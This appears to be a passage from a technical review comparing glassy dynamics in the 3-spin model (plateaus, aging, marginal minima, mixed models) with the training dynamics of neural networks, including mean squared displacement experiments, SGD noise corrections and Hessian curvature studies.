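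At low temperatures, the height of the plateau follows from the semicircle. Noise at temperature $T$ makes the configuration fluctuate with variance $T/\lambda$ along a direction with curvature $\lambda$. The fluctuations of two configurations recorded some time apart are independent, so the MSD is $2T$ times the average of $1/\lambda$. A formula from Folena and Zamponi gives $1/\sqrt{3}$ for this average at the threshold of the 3-spin model. The average stays finite, although some curvatures are almost zero, because the semicircle contains few eigenvalues near its edge. At a temperature of 0.1, the plateau should therefore lie near 0.115.

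At a temperature of 0.5 the wobble is too large for this estimate, which treats every valley as a parabola. Cugliandolo and Kurchan's solution replaces it with an exact condition on $q$, the value of the correlation at the plateau. For $p=3$ it reads

$$3q(1-q)^2=T^2$$

This is the marginality condition at positive temperature. It requires that the smallest curvature be zero, but for the free energy, which corrects the energy for the effect of thermal fluctuations. With $T=0.5$ the right-hand side is 0.25. The solution is $q\approx 0.64$, since $3\times 0.64\times 0.36^2\approx 0.249$. The plateau of the MSD then lies at

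$$2(1-q)\approx 0.72$$

At $T=0.1$ the same condition gives 0.119, close to the parabolic estimate.

The condition has another solution at $T=0.5$, near $q=0.10$, but the theory excludes it. In the glassy phase the ratio $x=(1-q)/q$ cannot exceed 1, so $q$ must be at least one half. This ratio describes how the slow drift responds to a small force. In equilibrium, the temperature fixes the relation between a system's spontaneous fluctuations and its response to a force. The wobble satisfies this relation at the true temperature $T$, while the drift satisfies it as if the temperature were $T/x$. For $q\approx 0.64$, $x$ is about 0.57, so the drift behaves as if the temperature were 0.88 instead of 0.5.

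At $q=1/2$ the two temperatures coincide and the glassy solution ends. Putting this value into the condition gives the dynamical transition temperature, $T=\sqrt{3/8}\approx 0.612$, which *Comparing Dynamics* also reports. Above this temperature, the system reaches equilibrium after a quench. A quench to $T=0.5$ ends inside the glassy phase because 0.5 is below the transition.

Numerical solutions of the full equations support the plateau formula. Lang, Citro and colleagues studied a quench to $T=1/2$ with couplings of twice the usual variance, which changes the condition to $6q(1-q)^2=T^2$ and its solution to $q\approx 0.767$. They found that the relation between response and correlation bends at this value, as the theory predicts. The value differs from 0.64 only because of the scale of the couplings. In the units used here, their quench ends at a temperature of about 0.35.

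The energy after a quench to temperature 0.5 also settles above the zero-temperature threshold, at about −0.89 per spin according to Cugliandolo and Kurchan's formula. Thermal noise keeps the system above the bottoms of the valleys, although the valleys are still those of the threshold.

*Comparing Dynamics* plots the MSD for this quench at several waiting times. At first the curves nearly coincide, because the wobble hardly depends on the system's age. Then each curve leaves the plateau, and it does so later for longer waiting times. Cugliandolo and Kurchan find that the correlation during this departure has the form

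$$C(t_w+t,\,t_w)=q\left(\frac{t_w}{t_w+t}\right)^{\nu}$$

with an exponent $\nu$ between 0 and 1 that their calculation leaves open. Only the ratio of the two times matters. If a system of age 100 needs 50 units of time to move a certain distance beyond the plateau, a system of age 10,000 needs 5,000.

The formula also implies that the correlation eventually falls to zero for every waiting time. The system drifts arbitrarily far from each configuration it has visited, although it never reaches equilibrium. Physicists call this weak ergodicity breaking. The plateau therefore reflects temporary confinement, not a system stuck in one minimum. The system escapes without having to cross a barrier.

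### Two ranges of time

All these results take the number of spins to infinity first and then consider long times, so they describe times that may be very long but do not grow with the size of the system. Ben Arous and colleagues remark that such times are typically much too short for the system to escape from a metastable state.

Barrier crossing happens on a separate range of timescales. Cugliandolo and Kurchan describe barriers between minima that are proportional to $N$ below the threshold and whose height per spin drops to zero around it. If a barrier is 0.01 per spin, a figure chosen only for illustration, and the temperature is 0.5, the usual exponential estimate of the waiting time contains a factor $e^{0.02N}$. This factor is about 500 million for 1,000 spins. For 90,000 spins, as many as the weights of a small network, it has 782 digits.

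Sellke proved that the two ranges differ in this way. One of his theorems shows that, at a low enough temperature, Langevin dynamics brings the energy within any chosen distance of the threshold in a time that does not depend on $N$, and with overwhelming probability the energy does not climb back above that level until a time exponential in $N$. This holds for every starting configuration, even one chosen with knowledge of the couplings. The proof follows the system near an approximate saddle, where the motion along each direction is nearly independent of the others. Displacement along the downward directions grows exponentially, and the energy lost this way soon exceeds the energy that noise adds along the other directions.

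His other theorem shows that if the starting configuration is independent of the couplings, the energy does not go below the threshold in any fixed time, however long. The proof compares Langevin dynamics with a broad class of algorithms whose output changes only moderately when the couplings change a little. No algorithm in this class can get below the threshold, and Langevin dynamics over a fixed time behaves almost like one of them. Together the two theorems confirm the 1993 prediction, at least in the low-temperature limit. For gradient descent at exactly zero temperature, Sellke could not prove that the system gets close to the threshold in a time independent of $N$.

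Computer simulations stay in the shorter range unless the system is small. Some landscapes also have a time scale between the two. In models with a hidden signal, for instance, descent may need a time proportional to $\log N$ to find the signal.

### When the energy mixes different products

The 3-spin model is a pure model because every term in its energy is a product of the same number of spins. A mixed model's energy combines products of different numbers of spins, such as three and four. The difference matters for neural networks because Littwin and Wolf's derivation for residual networks led to a mixed energy.

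In a pure model, the energy alone determines where the semicircle lies, so marginal minima exist at only one energy. In a mixed model, the semicircle's position also depends on how the energy is divided between the terms. In the 3+4 model, which gives both kinds of product equal weight, let $E_3$ and $E_4$ be their contributions to the energy per spin. The semicircle has its centre at $-(3E_3+4E_4)$ and a half-width of 6. A minimum with $E_3=-0.80$ and $E_4=-0.90$ and one with $E_3=-0.72$ and $E_4=-0.96$ are therefore both marginal, but their total energies are −1.70 and −1.68. Knowing that the system ends at a marginal minimum is thus not enough to determine its energy.

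Folena and colleagues tested how this freedom affects the dynamics. They let a 3+4 system reach equilibrium at some starting temperature, then followed gradient descent from there by solving the equations numerically. The model's threshold, the energy at which marginal minima outnumber all other stationary points, is about −1.690. When the starting temperature was high, the energy approached this threshold. When it was lower, but still above the dynamical transition at 0.805, the energy fell below the threshold and the system stayed correlated with its starting configuration. The pure 3-spin model never showed this behavior in the same test.

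Barrier crossing cannot explain the result, because the equations describe an infinite system at finite times and the descent had no noise. The system still aged and approached marginal minima, but these were deeper and near its starting point. Folena and colleagues conclude that, in optimisation, a carefully chosen start is useless in a pure model but can lead to a lower energy in a mixed one.

Training usually begins from random weights, which corresponds to an infinitely hot start. Folena and Zamponi examined this case for energies that mix products of two or three spins with products of up to 13. In their numerical solutions, the energy levelled off above the threshold, and the gap widened as the two kinds of product became more different. The systems again seemed to keep some memory of the start. For certain mixtures, the old formula puts the threshold below the ground state, which no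 dynamics can reach, so the 1993 solution must fail. The evidence is weaker for milder mixtures. Folena and Zamponi call their results not fully conclusive, because memory might fade at longer times than they could calculate.

Longer times are hard to reach because the equations involve the entire past, so on an evenly spaced grid the amount of computation grows with the cube of the time simulated. Going from a time of $10^3$, the limit of the earlier studies, to $10^7$ would take $10^{12}$ times as much computation. Lang, Sachdev and Diehl (2025), in *Numerical renormalization of glassy dynamics*, reached a time of $10^6$ by using a grid that is fine only where the functions change quickly. *DYNAMITE* extends the method to $10^7$.

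In the 3+4 model, Lang, Sachdev and Diehl found a sharp transition at a starting temperature 3.8% above the dynamical transition, whereas Folena and colleagues' approximate theory had put it about 13% above. When the system starts above this temperature, its energy tends to the threshold and the memory of its initial state disappears, as in the classic solution, but when it starts below, the energy ends lower than the threshold and some memory remains. Every mixture Lang and colleagues tried has such a transition, though at different temperatures, and pure models have none.

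If this is right, a random start should lead to the threshold in those mixtures, which fits poorly with Folena and Zamponi's results. The two studies weight the products differently, so they do not contradict each other outright. But *DYNAMITE*, which shares an author with the 2025 study, supports lasting memory and describes the loss of memory as limited to pure models. It also shows that after a random start, the energy of a mixture of three-spin and nine-spin products first falls roughly as $t^{-1/2}$ and then more slowly. This makes the question hard to settle, because extrapolating from the earlier stretch would give the wrong final energy.

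## How can training be tested for glassy behaviour?

The longer a quenched 3-spin model has evolved, the later its mean squared displacement (MSD) curves leave their plateau. Baity-Jesi and colleagues looked for this pattern in neural networks by recording how far the weights move during training. The experiment is easy to repeat, but its curves are harder to interpret because some kinds of motion unrelated to glasses also slow down with age.

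### The experiment

The software library PyTorch's standard procedure sets the initial weights. SGD then trains the network at a constant learning rate, the number that multiplies the gradient to give each step. Practitioners usually lower the learning rate during training, as *Train longer, generalize better* (Hoffer, Hubara and Soudry, 2017) describes. That would spoil this measurement, because smaller steps would slow the weights with age whatever the shape of the landscape.

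Time is the number of updates, with one update per batch. Machine-learning plots often count epochs instead, which are full passes through the training data. With batches of 100 images, one epoch of CIFAR-10 takes 500 updates. *Comparing Dynamics* plots time on a logarithmic scale, so the first 100 updates take up as much space as those from 10,000 to 1,000,000.

To record the MSD, one saves a copy of the weights at each waiting time $t_w$ and compares it with the weights after 1, 2, 4, 8, … further updates. Waiting times that double from 1 to about a million require 21 copies, with about 20 comparisons each. The extra computation becomes negligible as the run gets longer.

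Training runs for a fixed number of updates and in most cases continues long after the network classifies every training image correctly. The loss can still fall during this late period because it depends on how confident the outputs are, as well as whether they are correct. The late period is needed to find out whether aging ever stops.

### The four networks

The published curves come from four networks, each with its own dataset and settings:

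| Network | Layers | Images | Loss | Batch size | Learning rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wide | One hidden layer of 10,000 units | CIFAR-10 | Squared error | 100 | 0.1 |
| Fully connected | Layers of 100, 100 and 10 units | MNIST | Negative log-likelihood | 128 | 0.01 |
| Small convolutional | Two convolutional layers with 10 and 20 filters, then layers of 100 and 10 units | CIFAR-10 | Negative log-likelihood | 100 | 0.01 |
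| ResNet-18 | A residual network with 18 layers | CIFAR-100 | Not stated | 64 | 0.01 |

CIFAR-100 resembles CIFAR-10 but has 100 classes. The negative log-likelihood uses the softmax, a formula that turns the network's outputs into probabilities that add up to 1. The loss on an image is minus the logarithm of the probability of the correct class, so a probability of 0.5 gives a loss of 0.69 and 0.99 gives 0.01. The softmax never gives a probability of exactly 1, so this loss can approach zero but never reach it. The wide network instead passes its output through a sigmoid, which maps any number to the range from 0 to 1, and the difference between the result and the right answer is measured by the squared error.

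The fully connected network has about 90,000 weights, the small convolutional one 60,000 and ResNet-18 20 million. The wide network's width is a better guide to its size than the published weight count. *Comparing Dynamics* gives 300 million weights, but a CIFAR-10 image consists of 3,072 numbers, so 10,000 hidden units need about 31 million.

The wide network is a control. It resembles the networks for which Freeman and Bruna showed that barriers disappear as the hidden layer grows. If it ages too, barriers are an unlikely cause. Because the resemblance isn't exact, the absence of barriers in this network is expected but not proven.

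Repeat runs of the experiment will probably show some scatter. The team averaged the curves over eight random starts for the fully connected network and two for ResNet-18, but found averaging unnecessary for the other two networks. It also saw no significant difference when it added explicit regularisation, such as a penalty on large weights, and published the results without regularisation.

### Correcting for changing noise

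A glass at a fixed temperature has noise of constant strength. SGD noise comes from disagreement between the training examples, which changes as the network learns. The team estimated its strength from the variance of the per-example gradients:

$$D=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{1}{N}\,\big|\nabla \ell_i-\nabla L\big|^2$$

Here $\ell_i$ is the loss on example $i$, $L$ is the average loss over all $n$ examples, and $N$ is the number of weights. Suppose a network has one weight and four training examples, whose gradients are 0.3, 0.1, −0.1 and −0.3. The average gradient is zero, so full gradient descent would leave the weight unchanged, but $D$ is 0.05 and SGD keeps changing it. Computing $D$ requires a separate gradient for every example, and for some of the networks the team used only a subset of the training set.

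Averaging over a batch of $B$ examples divides the variance by $B$, and the learning rate $\alpha$ then multiplies the step. If noise alone moves the weights and successive steps are independent, the MSD after $t$ updates is

$$\Delta=\frac{\alpha^2 D}{B}\,t$$

Doubling the noise variance therefore doubles the MSD. To remove this effect, the team divided each curve by $D(t_w)$, the noise at the start of the measurement. If the curves for different waiting times then coincide, the apparent aging came only from a change in the noise. The rescaled curves still contain the factor $\alpha^2/B$, which is $10^{-4}$ for the wide network and $10^{-6}$ for the small convolutional one, so their heights can be compared only within a network.

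The correction fails when $D$ changes much during the measurement itself. Suppose every per-example gradient shrinks in proportion to 1/time, so that $D$ falls as 1/time². The total noise between $t_w$ and $t_w+t$ is then $D(t_w)$ multiplied by

$$\frac{t_w\,t}{t_w+t}$$

instead of by $t$. The rescaled MSD is half the expected value at $t=t_w$ and a tenth of it at $t=9t_w$. In the end it levels off, as if something confined the weights, although they are moving freely and merely running out of noise. Adding up $D$ over the whole interval would avoid this false plateau, but it requires more measurements of $D$. *Comparing Dynamics* acknowledges that its rescaling is approximate and works well only while $D$ changes slowly compared with $t$. For deeper residual networks the rescaled curves coincided less well, and the team suspected the noise estimate.

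The formula also assumes that noise is independent from one update to the next, but training normally uses each example once per epoch, which makes the noise correlated. Kühn and Rosenow (2023), in *Correlated Noise in Epoch-Based Stochastic Gradient Descent*, point out that if the weights hardly change during an epoch, the noise must add up to zero over that epoch, because the batches together make up the whole dataset. With 500 batches per epoch, a weight moved only by noise has half the predicted MSD 250 updates into the epoch and is back where it began at the end. Measurements over 20 epochs late in a network's training closely followed their formula for this correlation. The correlation makes weights fluctuate less along nearly flat directions than they would under independent noise. *Comparing Dynamics* does not state how it drew its batches, so its curves may or may not show this effect.

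### Reference curves

A power law appears as a straight line when both axes are logarithmic, and the line's slope is the exponent. This makes it easy to compare a measured MSD with the curves for simple kinds of motion.

In free diffusion, each update adds an independent random step with variance $s^2$. The variances of independent steps add up, so

$$\Delta=s^2t$$

The slope is 1 and the waiting time makes no difference.

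A quadratic well is a valley with constant curvature $k$. Under Langevin dynamics at temperature $T$, a weight in the well settles into fluctuations with variance $T/k$, and its correlation with its earlier position decays as $e^{-kt}$. The MSD is twice the variance minus twice the correlation:

$$\Delta=\frac{2T}{k}\left(1-e^{-kt}\right)$$

In a harmonic well of stiffness $k$ at temperature $T$, the mean squared displacement (MSD) first grows as in diffusion, then stays at $2T/k$. A penalty on large weights creates such a well around zero, regardless of the data. Kerr Winter and Janssen (2024), in *Glassy dynamics in deep neural networks*, trained networks with this penalty using SGD and found that the MSD levelled off near $10^{-4}$, about the value they expected from the penalty alone. A plateau is therefore weak evidence for a glass unless the network is trained without the penalty.

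If a weight drifts at a constant speed $v$, it covers a distance $vt$, so

$$\Delta=v^2t^2$$

and the slope is 2. When noise and drift act together, the two contributions add, and drift dominates after $s^2/v^2$ updates. This can take a while. Hoffer and colleagues found that the average step of SGD is typically orders of magnitude smaller than its random part. If it is a hundredth of the random part and keeps its direction, drift overtakes diffusion only after 10,000 updates, and a shorter measurement would miss it.

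A plateau followed by escape appears when a weight rattles in a well whose centre itself diffuses slowly. If the centre's own MSD is $\varepsilon t$, then

$$\Delta=\frac{2T}{k}\left(1-e^{-kt}\right)+\varepsilon t$$

With $k=0.1$, a plateau height of 0.02 and $\varepsilon=2\times10^{-6}$, the curve flattens after about 10 updates and rises clearly again after about 10,000. The curve is the same for every waiting time, so this model has a plateau but does not age. In the 3-spin model, the time taken to escape the plateau grows in proportion to the system's age. Evidence for similar behaviour in a network would have to include both a plateau and an escape that comes later when the waiting time is longer.

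Measured slopes often lie between these simple cases. *Anomalous diffusion dynamics of learning in deep neural networks* (2020) reports slopes mostly above 1 early in SGD training and below 1 later, and notes that this change is not unique to deep networks. In *The Limiting Dynamics of SGD* (2021), Kunin, Sagastuy-Brena and colleagues resumed training five image classifiers whose performance had already converged. The weights of all five kept moving away from where they had resumed, and the squared distance grew as a power of the number of updates. In ResNet-18, the exponent changed with the learning rate, the batch size and the momentum, a setting that carries part of each step over into the next. A larger learning rate made the weights spread more slowly. Because the slope depends on the optimiser's settings, a value other than 1 does not directly measure the landscape.

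### Aging on a smooth slope

The 2-spin model ages although its landscape is not rough. Aging does not require any randomness either. Take a single weight with the loss $e^{-w}$, a smooth slope that falls forever and has no minimum and no barriers. Gradient descent gives

$$\frac{dw}{dt}=e^{-w}$$

whose solution at long times is $w=\ln t$. The weight keeps moving in the same direction, but ever more slowly, because the slope flattens as the loss falls. More generally, if $w(t)=c\ln t$, the displacement between $t_w$ and $t_w+t$ is $c\ln(t_w+t)-c\ln t_w$, so

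$$\Delta(t_w,t_w+t)=c^2\left[\ln\!\left(1+\frac{t}{t_w}\right)\right]^2$$

For a measurement that lasts 1,000 updates, this compares with the other kinds of motion as follows:

| Motion | MSD at $t_w=1{,}000$ | MSD at $t_w=10{,}000$ |
|---|---|---|
| Free diffusion | $1{,}000\,s^2$ | $1{,}000\,s^2$ |
| Steady drift | $1{,}000{,}000\,v^2$ | $1{,}000{,}000\,v^2$ |
| Logarithmic drift | $0.480\,c^2$ | $0.0091\,c^2$ |

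The MSD of the logarithmic drift is about 53 times smaller at the longer waiting time. It also depends only on the ratio $t/t_w$, as it does for the slow part of the 3-spin model's motion. This is aging by the usual definition, so anyone who tested only for a dependence on $t_w$ would mistake the smooth slope for a glass.

Real learning problems can behave this way. Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, studied linear classifiers on data that a linear rule can separate perfectly. For the logistic loss, a two-class relative of the negative log-likelihood, they proved that the weights follow

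$$w(t)=\hat w\ln t+\rho(t)$$

The fixed vector $\hat w$ points towards the rule that separates the classes by the widest margin, and for almost all datasets the remainder $\rho(t)$ stays bounded. Once every example is on the correct side, the loss can approach zero only if the weights keep growing. But the gradients shrink as the predictions become more confident, and the loss falls no faster than about $1/t$. The per-example gradients shrink at the same rate, and this is the case in which dividing by $D(t_w)$ produces a false plateau.

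The theorem covers gradient descent without noise and, except in a restricted case, does not extend to deep networks. But at least two of the four networks in the 2018 experiment use a loss with the same kind of exponential tail, and their training continued long after they reached perfect accuracy. Logarithmic drift is therefore a serious alternative explanation for any late aging in these networks.

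Hoffer and colleagues had observed logarithmic growth in a deep network, but attributed it to a rough loss landscape. In a 44-layer residual network, the distance of the weights from their starting point grew as the logarithm of the number of updates early in training. They modelled this as a random walk on a random landscape. In this model, to travel a distance $d$, the weights must cross barriers whose height grows in proportion to $d$, which takes time exponential in $d$, so the distance grows only as $\ln t$. The two explanations concern different phases of training, but together they show that very different landscapes can produce the same logarithmic curve.

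The two-time MSD can help distinguish smooth drift from a glass. When $t$ is much shorter than $t_w$, logarithmic drift gives an MSD close to $c^2(t/t_w)^2$. This has a slope of 2 on a log-log plot, and its height depends on the waiting time even at the shortest times, where the 3-spin model's curves for different waiting times nearly coincide. But noise can hide this signature. A more direct check would compare the displacements over two successive intervals. Drift moves the weights in the same direction both times, while the two displacements of a freely diffusing weight are unrelated. The MSD doesn't show this because it keeps only the size of each displacement.

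The choice of quantity can create aging too. *Off equilibrium dynamics and aging in unfrustrated systems* treats the plain random walk as the simplest system out of equilibrium. Its MSD doesn't age, but the correlation between its positions at $t_w$ and $t_w+t$, measured from the starting point, is

$$\sqrt{\frac{t_w}{t_w+t}}$$

For $t=1{,}000$ this is 0.71 at a waiting time of 1,000 and 0.95 at 10,000. The two positions look more alike at the longer waiting time only because the walk has already gone further from its start. *Aging Random Walks* finds aging in a random walk near a wall and also warns of pitfalls in identifying it. The MSD is therefore safer for networks, whose weights are not confined to a sphere.

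### What the weights do not reveal

The MSD measures changes in the weights, but these changes may not affect what the network computes. Multiplying all the weights into a ReLU by a positive number and dividing all the weights out of it by the same number leaves the output unchanged. For example, if a unit has an incoming weight of 2 and an outgoing weight of 0.5, doubling the first and halving the second gives 4 and 0.25. The MSD of the two weights is about 2.03, but the network still computes the same function. To detect a change in the function, one must also compare the outputs on a fixed set of images.

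Averaging over all the weights also gives the largest layers the most influence. In the fully connected network, about 88% of the weights are in the first layer and only about 1% are in the last, so the last layer could freeze completely without visibly changing the curve.

Averaging can hide a plateau for a similar reason. Suppose half the weights sit in wells of curvature $k$ and the other half diffuse freely at the same temperature. The confined half adds at most $T/k$ to the MSD, and the free half adds $Tt$. These contributions become equal at about $t=1/k$, just when the confined half would begin to show a plateau, so the combined curve never flattens. A missing plateau therefore shows that a substantial share of the motion is unconfined, but not that every direction is free. Separate curves for each layer, or for directions of high and low curvature, would be more informative.

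SGD also lacks a true temperature. With thermal noise, the weights would fluctuate with six times the variance along a direction six times flatter. Kunin and colleagues followed ResNet-18 along two directions whose curvatures differed by about this factor, and the weights spread about equally far in both. They explain this by SGD noise being stronger along steeper directions, so the weights move as if on a modified loss in which the two curvatures are equal. The single number $D$ cannot describe how the noise varies with direction. Kerr Winter and Janssen used added thermal noise instead for most of their dynamic measurements, because SGD noise is correlated in time and varies in strength.

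Finally, Baity-Jesi and colleagues did not measure a response function, although the theory of the 3-spin model predicts one. In equilibrium at temperature $T$, a small constant force $h$ that starts at $t_w$ shifts a weight by an average of

$$\frac{h}{2T}\,\Delta(t_w,t_w+t)$$

One could test this by training two copies of a network on the same batches from $t_w$ onwards, with a small extra slope in the loss of one copy. In the 3-spin model, the slow drift responds as if the system were hotter than it is. Ordinary SGD has no value of $T$ to put into the formula, so a clean test would need thermal noise. Even then, the result would need careful interpretation. A plain random walk satisfies the relation above exactly, but *Ageing Properties of Critical Systems* lists its ratio of response to fluctuation as only half the equilibrium value when the correlation function is used instead of the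 MSD.

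## What does training share with a glass while the loss falls?

Training slows down as the loss falls, much as a glass slows down as its energy falls. In all four networks of the 2018 experiment, the later the measurement began, the longer the weights took to travel a given distance. The spins of a quenched 3-spin model show the same pattern, which is called aging. Baity-Jesi and colleagues attributed the networks' slowdown to flat directions rather than barriers, and later curvature measurements support part of their explanation. But aging is weak evidence that the networks are glassy, because a smooth bowl with a single minimum can produce it too.

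### Two periods of training

*Comparing Dynamics* divides a training run at two times, $t_1$ and $t_2$. Before $t_1$, the loss and the accuracy hardly change. Between $t_1$ and $t_2$, the loss falls roughly linearly in the logarithm of time, getting close to zero at $t_2$. In the wide network, the changes are too gradual to place the two times precisely.

When the loss falls linearly with the logarithm of time, each tenfold increase in the number of updates lowers it by the same amount. If the loss drops by 0.7 between updates 100 and 1,000, it drops by another 0.7 between updates 1,000 and 10,000.

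Before $t_1$, the MSD curves for different waiting times coincide. Free diffusion and steady drift both have this property, so the weights may be moving freely even though the loss barely changes. The flat start of the loss curve may also be partly due to the logarithmic time axis. Just after a quench, the energy of the 3-spin model falls at a constant rate of 1.5, but by time 0.01 it has completed less than 2% of its total fall, so the curve looks flat on a logarithmic time axis.

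A real delay doesn't require a barrier either. Suppose both weights of the toy network with loss $(w_1w_2-1)^2$ start at 0.01, close to the saddle, and the learning rate is 0.01. After 115 updates the weights have grown about tenfold, but the loss has fallen only from 1.00 to 0.98.

Between $t_1$ and $t_2$ the MSD curves separate: the later the measurement starts, the slower the motion. Networks share this aging with the glass. Each curve then suddenly flattens when the total training time reaches $t_2$, whatever the waiting time. In the 3-spin model, the plateau instead comes before the slow drift and lasts longer in an older system.

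### Differences from the 3-spin curves

In several of the networks, the loss falls more slowly than the power law of the 3-spin model. One can compare the shapes of the curves even though updates and physical time are different units, because changing the unit only shifts a curve sideways on a logarithmic time axis. If the loss falls to zero linearly in the logarithm of time between updates 100 and 100,000, two thirds of it remains after the first tenfold increase in time. A power law with exponent −2/3, the value for the 3-spin model at zero temperature, would leave about 22% of the excess energy.

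The short-time parts of the MSD curves differ as well. In the glass they nearly coincide, but in the networks they do not during the descent, even after division by the noise strength $D(t_w)$. The expected MSD after a single update suggests a reason:

$$\Delta(t_w,t_w+1)=\alpha^2\left(\frac{|\nabla L|^2}{N}+\frac{D}{B}\right)$$

The first term is the drift caused by the average gradient, and dividing by $D$ does not remove it. The second term is batch noise, which the division makes the same for every waiting time. The curves could therefore separate because the drift weakens with age or because the estimate of $D$ is inaccurate, and we can't tell which from the published curves.

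### Barriers or flat directions?

The main argument against barriers is that the networks come close to zero loss within an ordinary training run, whereas a $p$-spin model of this size would in practice never reach the bottom of its landscape.

This argument excludes barriers whose height grows with the number of weights, but lower ones remain possible. If each update counts as one attempt, the usual exponential estimate implies that a run of a million updates could cross barriers about 14 times as high as the effective temperature of the noise. If training met a series of such barriers, each higher than the last, its progress would also be roughly logarithmic in time, so the shape of the loss curve cannot rule them out.

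Training without noise is a better test. *Empirical Analysis of the Hessian of Over-Parametrized Neural Networks* (Sagun, Evci and colleagues, 2017) describes an earlier experiment that trained a network with two hidden layers on MNIST. Full-batch gradient descent and SGD, with the same step size, reached the same training loss after the same number of updates. Full-batch descent has no noise to carry it over a barrier, although a large step can still jump across a narrow one.

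The wide one-layer network, the control that probably has no significant barriers, offers further support because it ages too.

Other researchers looked for barriers by computing the loss along straight lines between weights saved at different times. *Using Mode Connectivity for Loss Landscape Analysis* (2018) reports none between three pairs of checkpoints from an ordinary SGD run, but does find barriers when the schedule repeatedly raises the learning rate. *Revisiting "Qualitatively Characterizing Neural Network Optimization Problems"* (2020) examines lines from many points in a run to the final weights. For the image classifiers VGG-16 and ResNet-20, a line that starts at about update 16 of 62,560 already meets a barrier, but lines that start after update 8,000 for VGG-16, or 2,000 for ResNet-20, do not. Training may not have crossed the barriers on these lines, since its actual path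 can curve around them. The results are therefore good evidence against barriers late in the descent, but they don't settle whether training crosses any early on.

The landscape can be uneven even when training crosses no barriers. *A Walk with SGD* (2018) found that full-batch gradient descent soon begins to bounce between the walls of a valley. Under SGD, the paper found that the lowest loss on the line between consecutive updates repeatedly rises and falls. The valley floor is therefore uneven, and SGD may avoid its bumps by travelling above them.

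### Curvature during the descent

*Comparing Dynamics* attributes the slowdown to a growing number of flat directions, but it cites earlier work for this growth and does not measure it. In one of the cited studies, Sagun and colleagues computed the exact Hessian spectrum of a network with 5,000 weights at random initialization and after training, but not in between. Many eigenvalues were already near zero at initialization. Some small negative eigenvalues remained after training, so the network had not reached a local minimum even though the loss had long since stopped falling noticeably.

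Sagun and colleagues also give a reason to expect flat directions. For a network with a single output $f$, the Hessian is the sum of two parts:

$$\nabla^2L=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ell_i''\,\nabla f_i\,\nabla f_i^{T}+\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ell_i'\,\nabla^2 f_i$$

Here $\ell_i'$ and $\ell_i''$ are the first and second derivatives of the loss on example $i$ with respect to the output. For the usual convex losses, the first sum has no negative eigenvalues and at most $n$ nonzero ones. With more weights than examples, it therefore has zero curvature in many directions. Any negative curvature must come from the second sum. For squared error, $\ell_i'$ is proportional to the error on example $i$, so the second sum shrinks as the network fits the data.

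In the toy network at $w_1=w_2=a$, the curvature perpendicular to the diagonal is $2(1-a^2)$, twice the remaining error. It shrinks from 2 at the saddle to 0 at the solution, so a flat direction emerges as the loss falls. In larger networks, *How noise affects the Hessian spectrum in overparameterized neural networks* (2019) reports that the sum of the negative eigenvalues depends linearly on the training loss, though the measurements started from an already trained network.

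*An Investigation into Neural Net Optimization via Hessian Eigenvalue Density* (Ghorbani, Krishnan and Xiao, 2019) tracked the full Hessian spectrum during training. In a residual network with 460,000 weights on CIFAR-10, large negative eigenvalues dominated at the start but disappeared within 400 updates, less than 1% of the run. The spectrum's overall shape then changed little, with more than 99.99% of the eigenvalues near zero and so fewer than 46 clearly curved directions.

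This pattern differs from that of the glass, where the whole semicircle slides gradually as the energy falls. It also fits poorly with the idea that the number of flat directions keeps growing throughout the descent, since nearly all directions are already flat after a few hundred updates. On a logarithmic scale, however, those updates are a large part of the run, because 400 lies more than halfway along an axis from 1 to 100,000. Ghorbani and colleagues did not measure how far the weights moved, so it is unclear how this early change lines up with $t_1$ and $t_2$.

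Their results on ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs, were less clear. At the end of training, the negative eigenvalues of a ResNet-18 had almost the same total size as the positive ones, 0.434 against 0.449. This network does not reach zero loss on ImageNet, so its remaining errors keep the second part of the Hessian from vanishing.

Recent theory also describes a Hessian spectrum unlike the glass's. *Phase Transitions for Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) proves that, for a class of networks, the bulk of the Hessian's eigenvalues follows a generalised Marchenko–Pastur law during gradient descent. The ordinary law describes the eigenvalues of the covariance matrix of random data. Learning adds only outliers, which are separate from the bulk. In *Eigenvalues of the Hessian in Deep Learning*, Arjevani (2026) traces the bulk near zero and the outliers of trained models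 to a nearby, much more symmetric configuration, whose symmetry forces many eigenvalues to be equal.

### Do flat directions set the pace?

A flat direction slows the fall of the loss only if moving along it can still reduce the loss. The toy network's flat direction follows the curve of perfect solutions, so moving along it doesn't reduce the loss. Larger networks have many directions that are nearly but not exactly flat. In a residual network without batch normalisation, which rescales the signals inside a network, Ghorbani and colleagues found that eigenvalues close to zero made up almost half of the total absolute curvature.

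Their effect on training is easiest to see in a quadratic bowl. Each update of gradient descent multiplies the distance from the minimum along a direction of curvature $\lambda$ by $1-\alpha\lambda$, where $\alpha$ is the learning rate. Take six perpendicular directions with curvatures 1, 0.1, 0.01 and so on down to 0.00001. Give each a sixth of the initial loss, and set the learning rate to 1:

| Updates | Loss remaining |
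|---|---|
| 10 | 65% |
| 100 | 49% |
| 1,000 | 32% |
| 10,000 | 16% |

The bowl has one minimum, no barriers and no noise, yet its loss falls linearly in the logarithm of time, as in the networks. Every tenfold increase in time removes about a sixth of the initial loss. The bowl also ages. Over 1,000 updates, its MSD is about seven times smaller when measured from update 10,000 than from update 1,000. As in the networks, the MSD curves for different waiting times differ even at the shortest times.

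Like the logarithmic drift on a smooth slope, this example shows that aging is weak support for the spin-glass analogy. The shared behaviour does establish that both systems relax over a very wide range of times, and that both can slow down without having to cross barriers that grow with system size. It gives little information about how rough the landscape is or how many minima it has.

Experiments that alter the updates test the role of flat directions more directly. *Gradient Descent Happens in a Tiny Subspace* (2018) reports that the gradient soon lies mostly in the few steepest directions of the loss, and suggests that learning may happen there. In a language network with two million weights, however, Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2025, *BSFA*) found that the loss stopped falling when they kept only the part of each update along the two steepest directions. Training continued when they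 kept only the remaining, flatter part. Tripling that part made training much faster, while changing the steep part mainly affected stability.

*Accelerating Neural Network Training Along Sharp and Flat Directions* (2025) describes the same split in image classifiers. *Worker Disagreement Reveals Sharp Directions in Local SGD* (2026) extends it to local SGD, in which several copies of a network train separately and periodically average their changes. Most of each gradient points across the valley, but most of the progress comes from the much smaller part that points along it.

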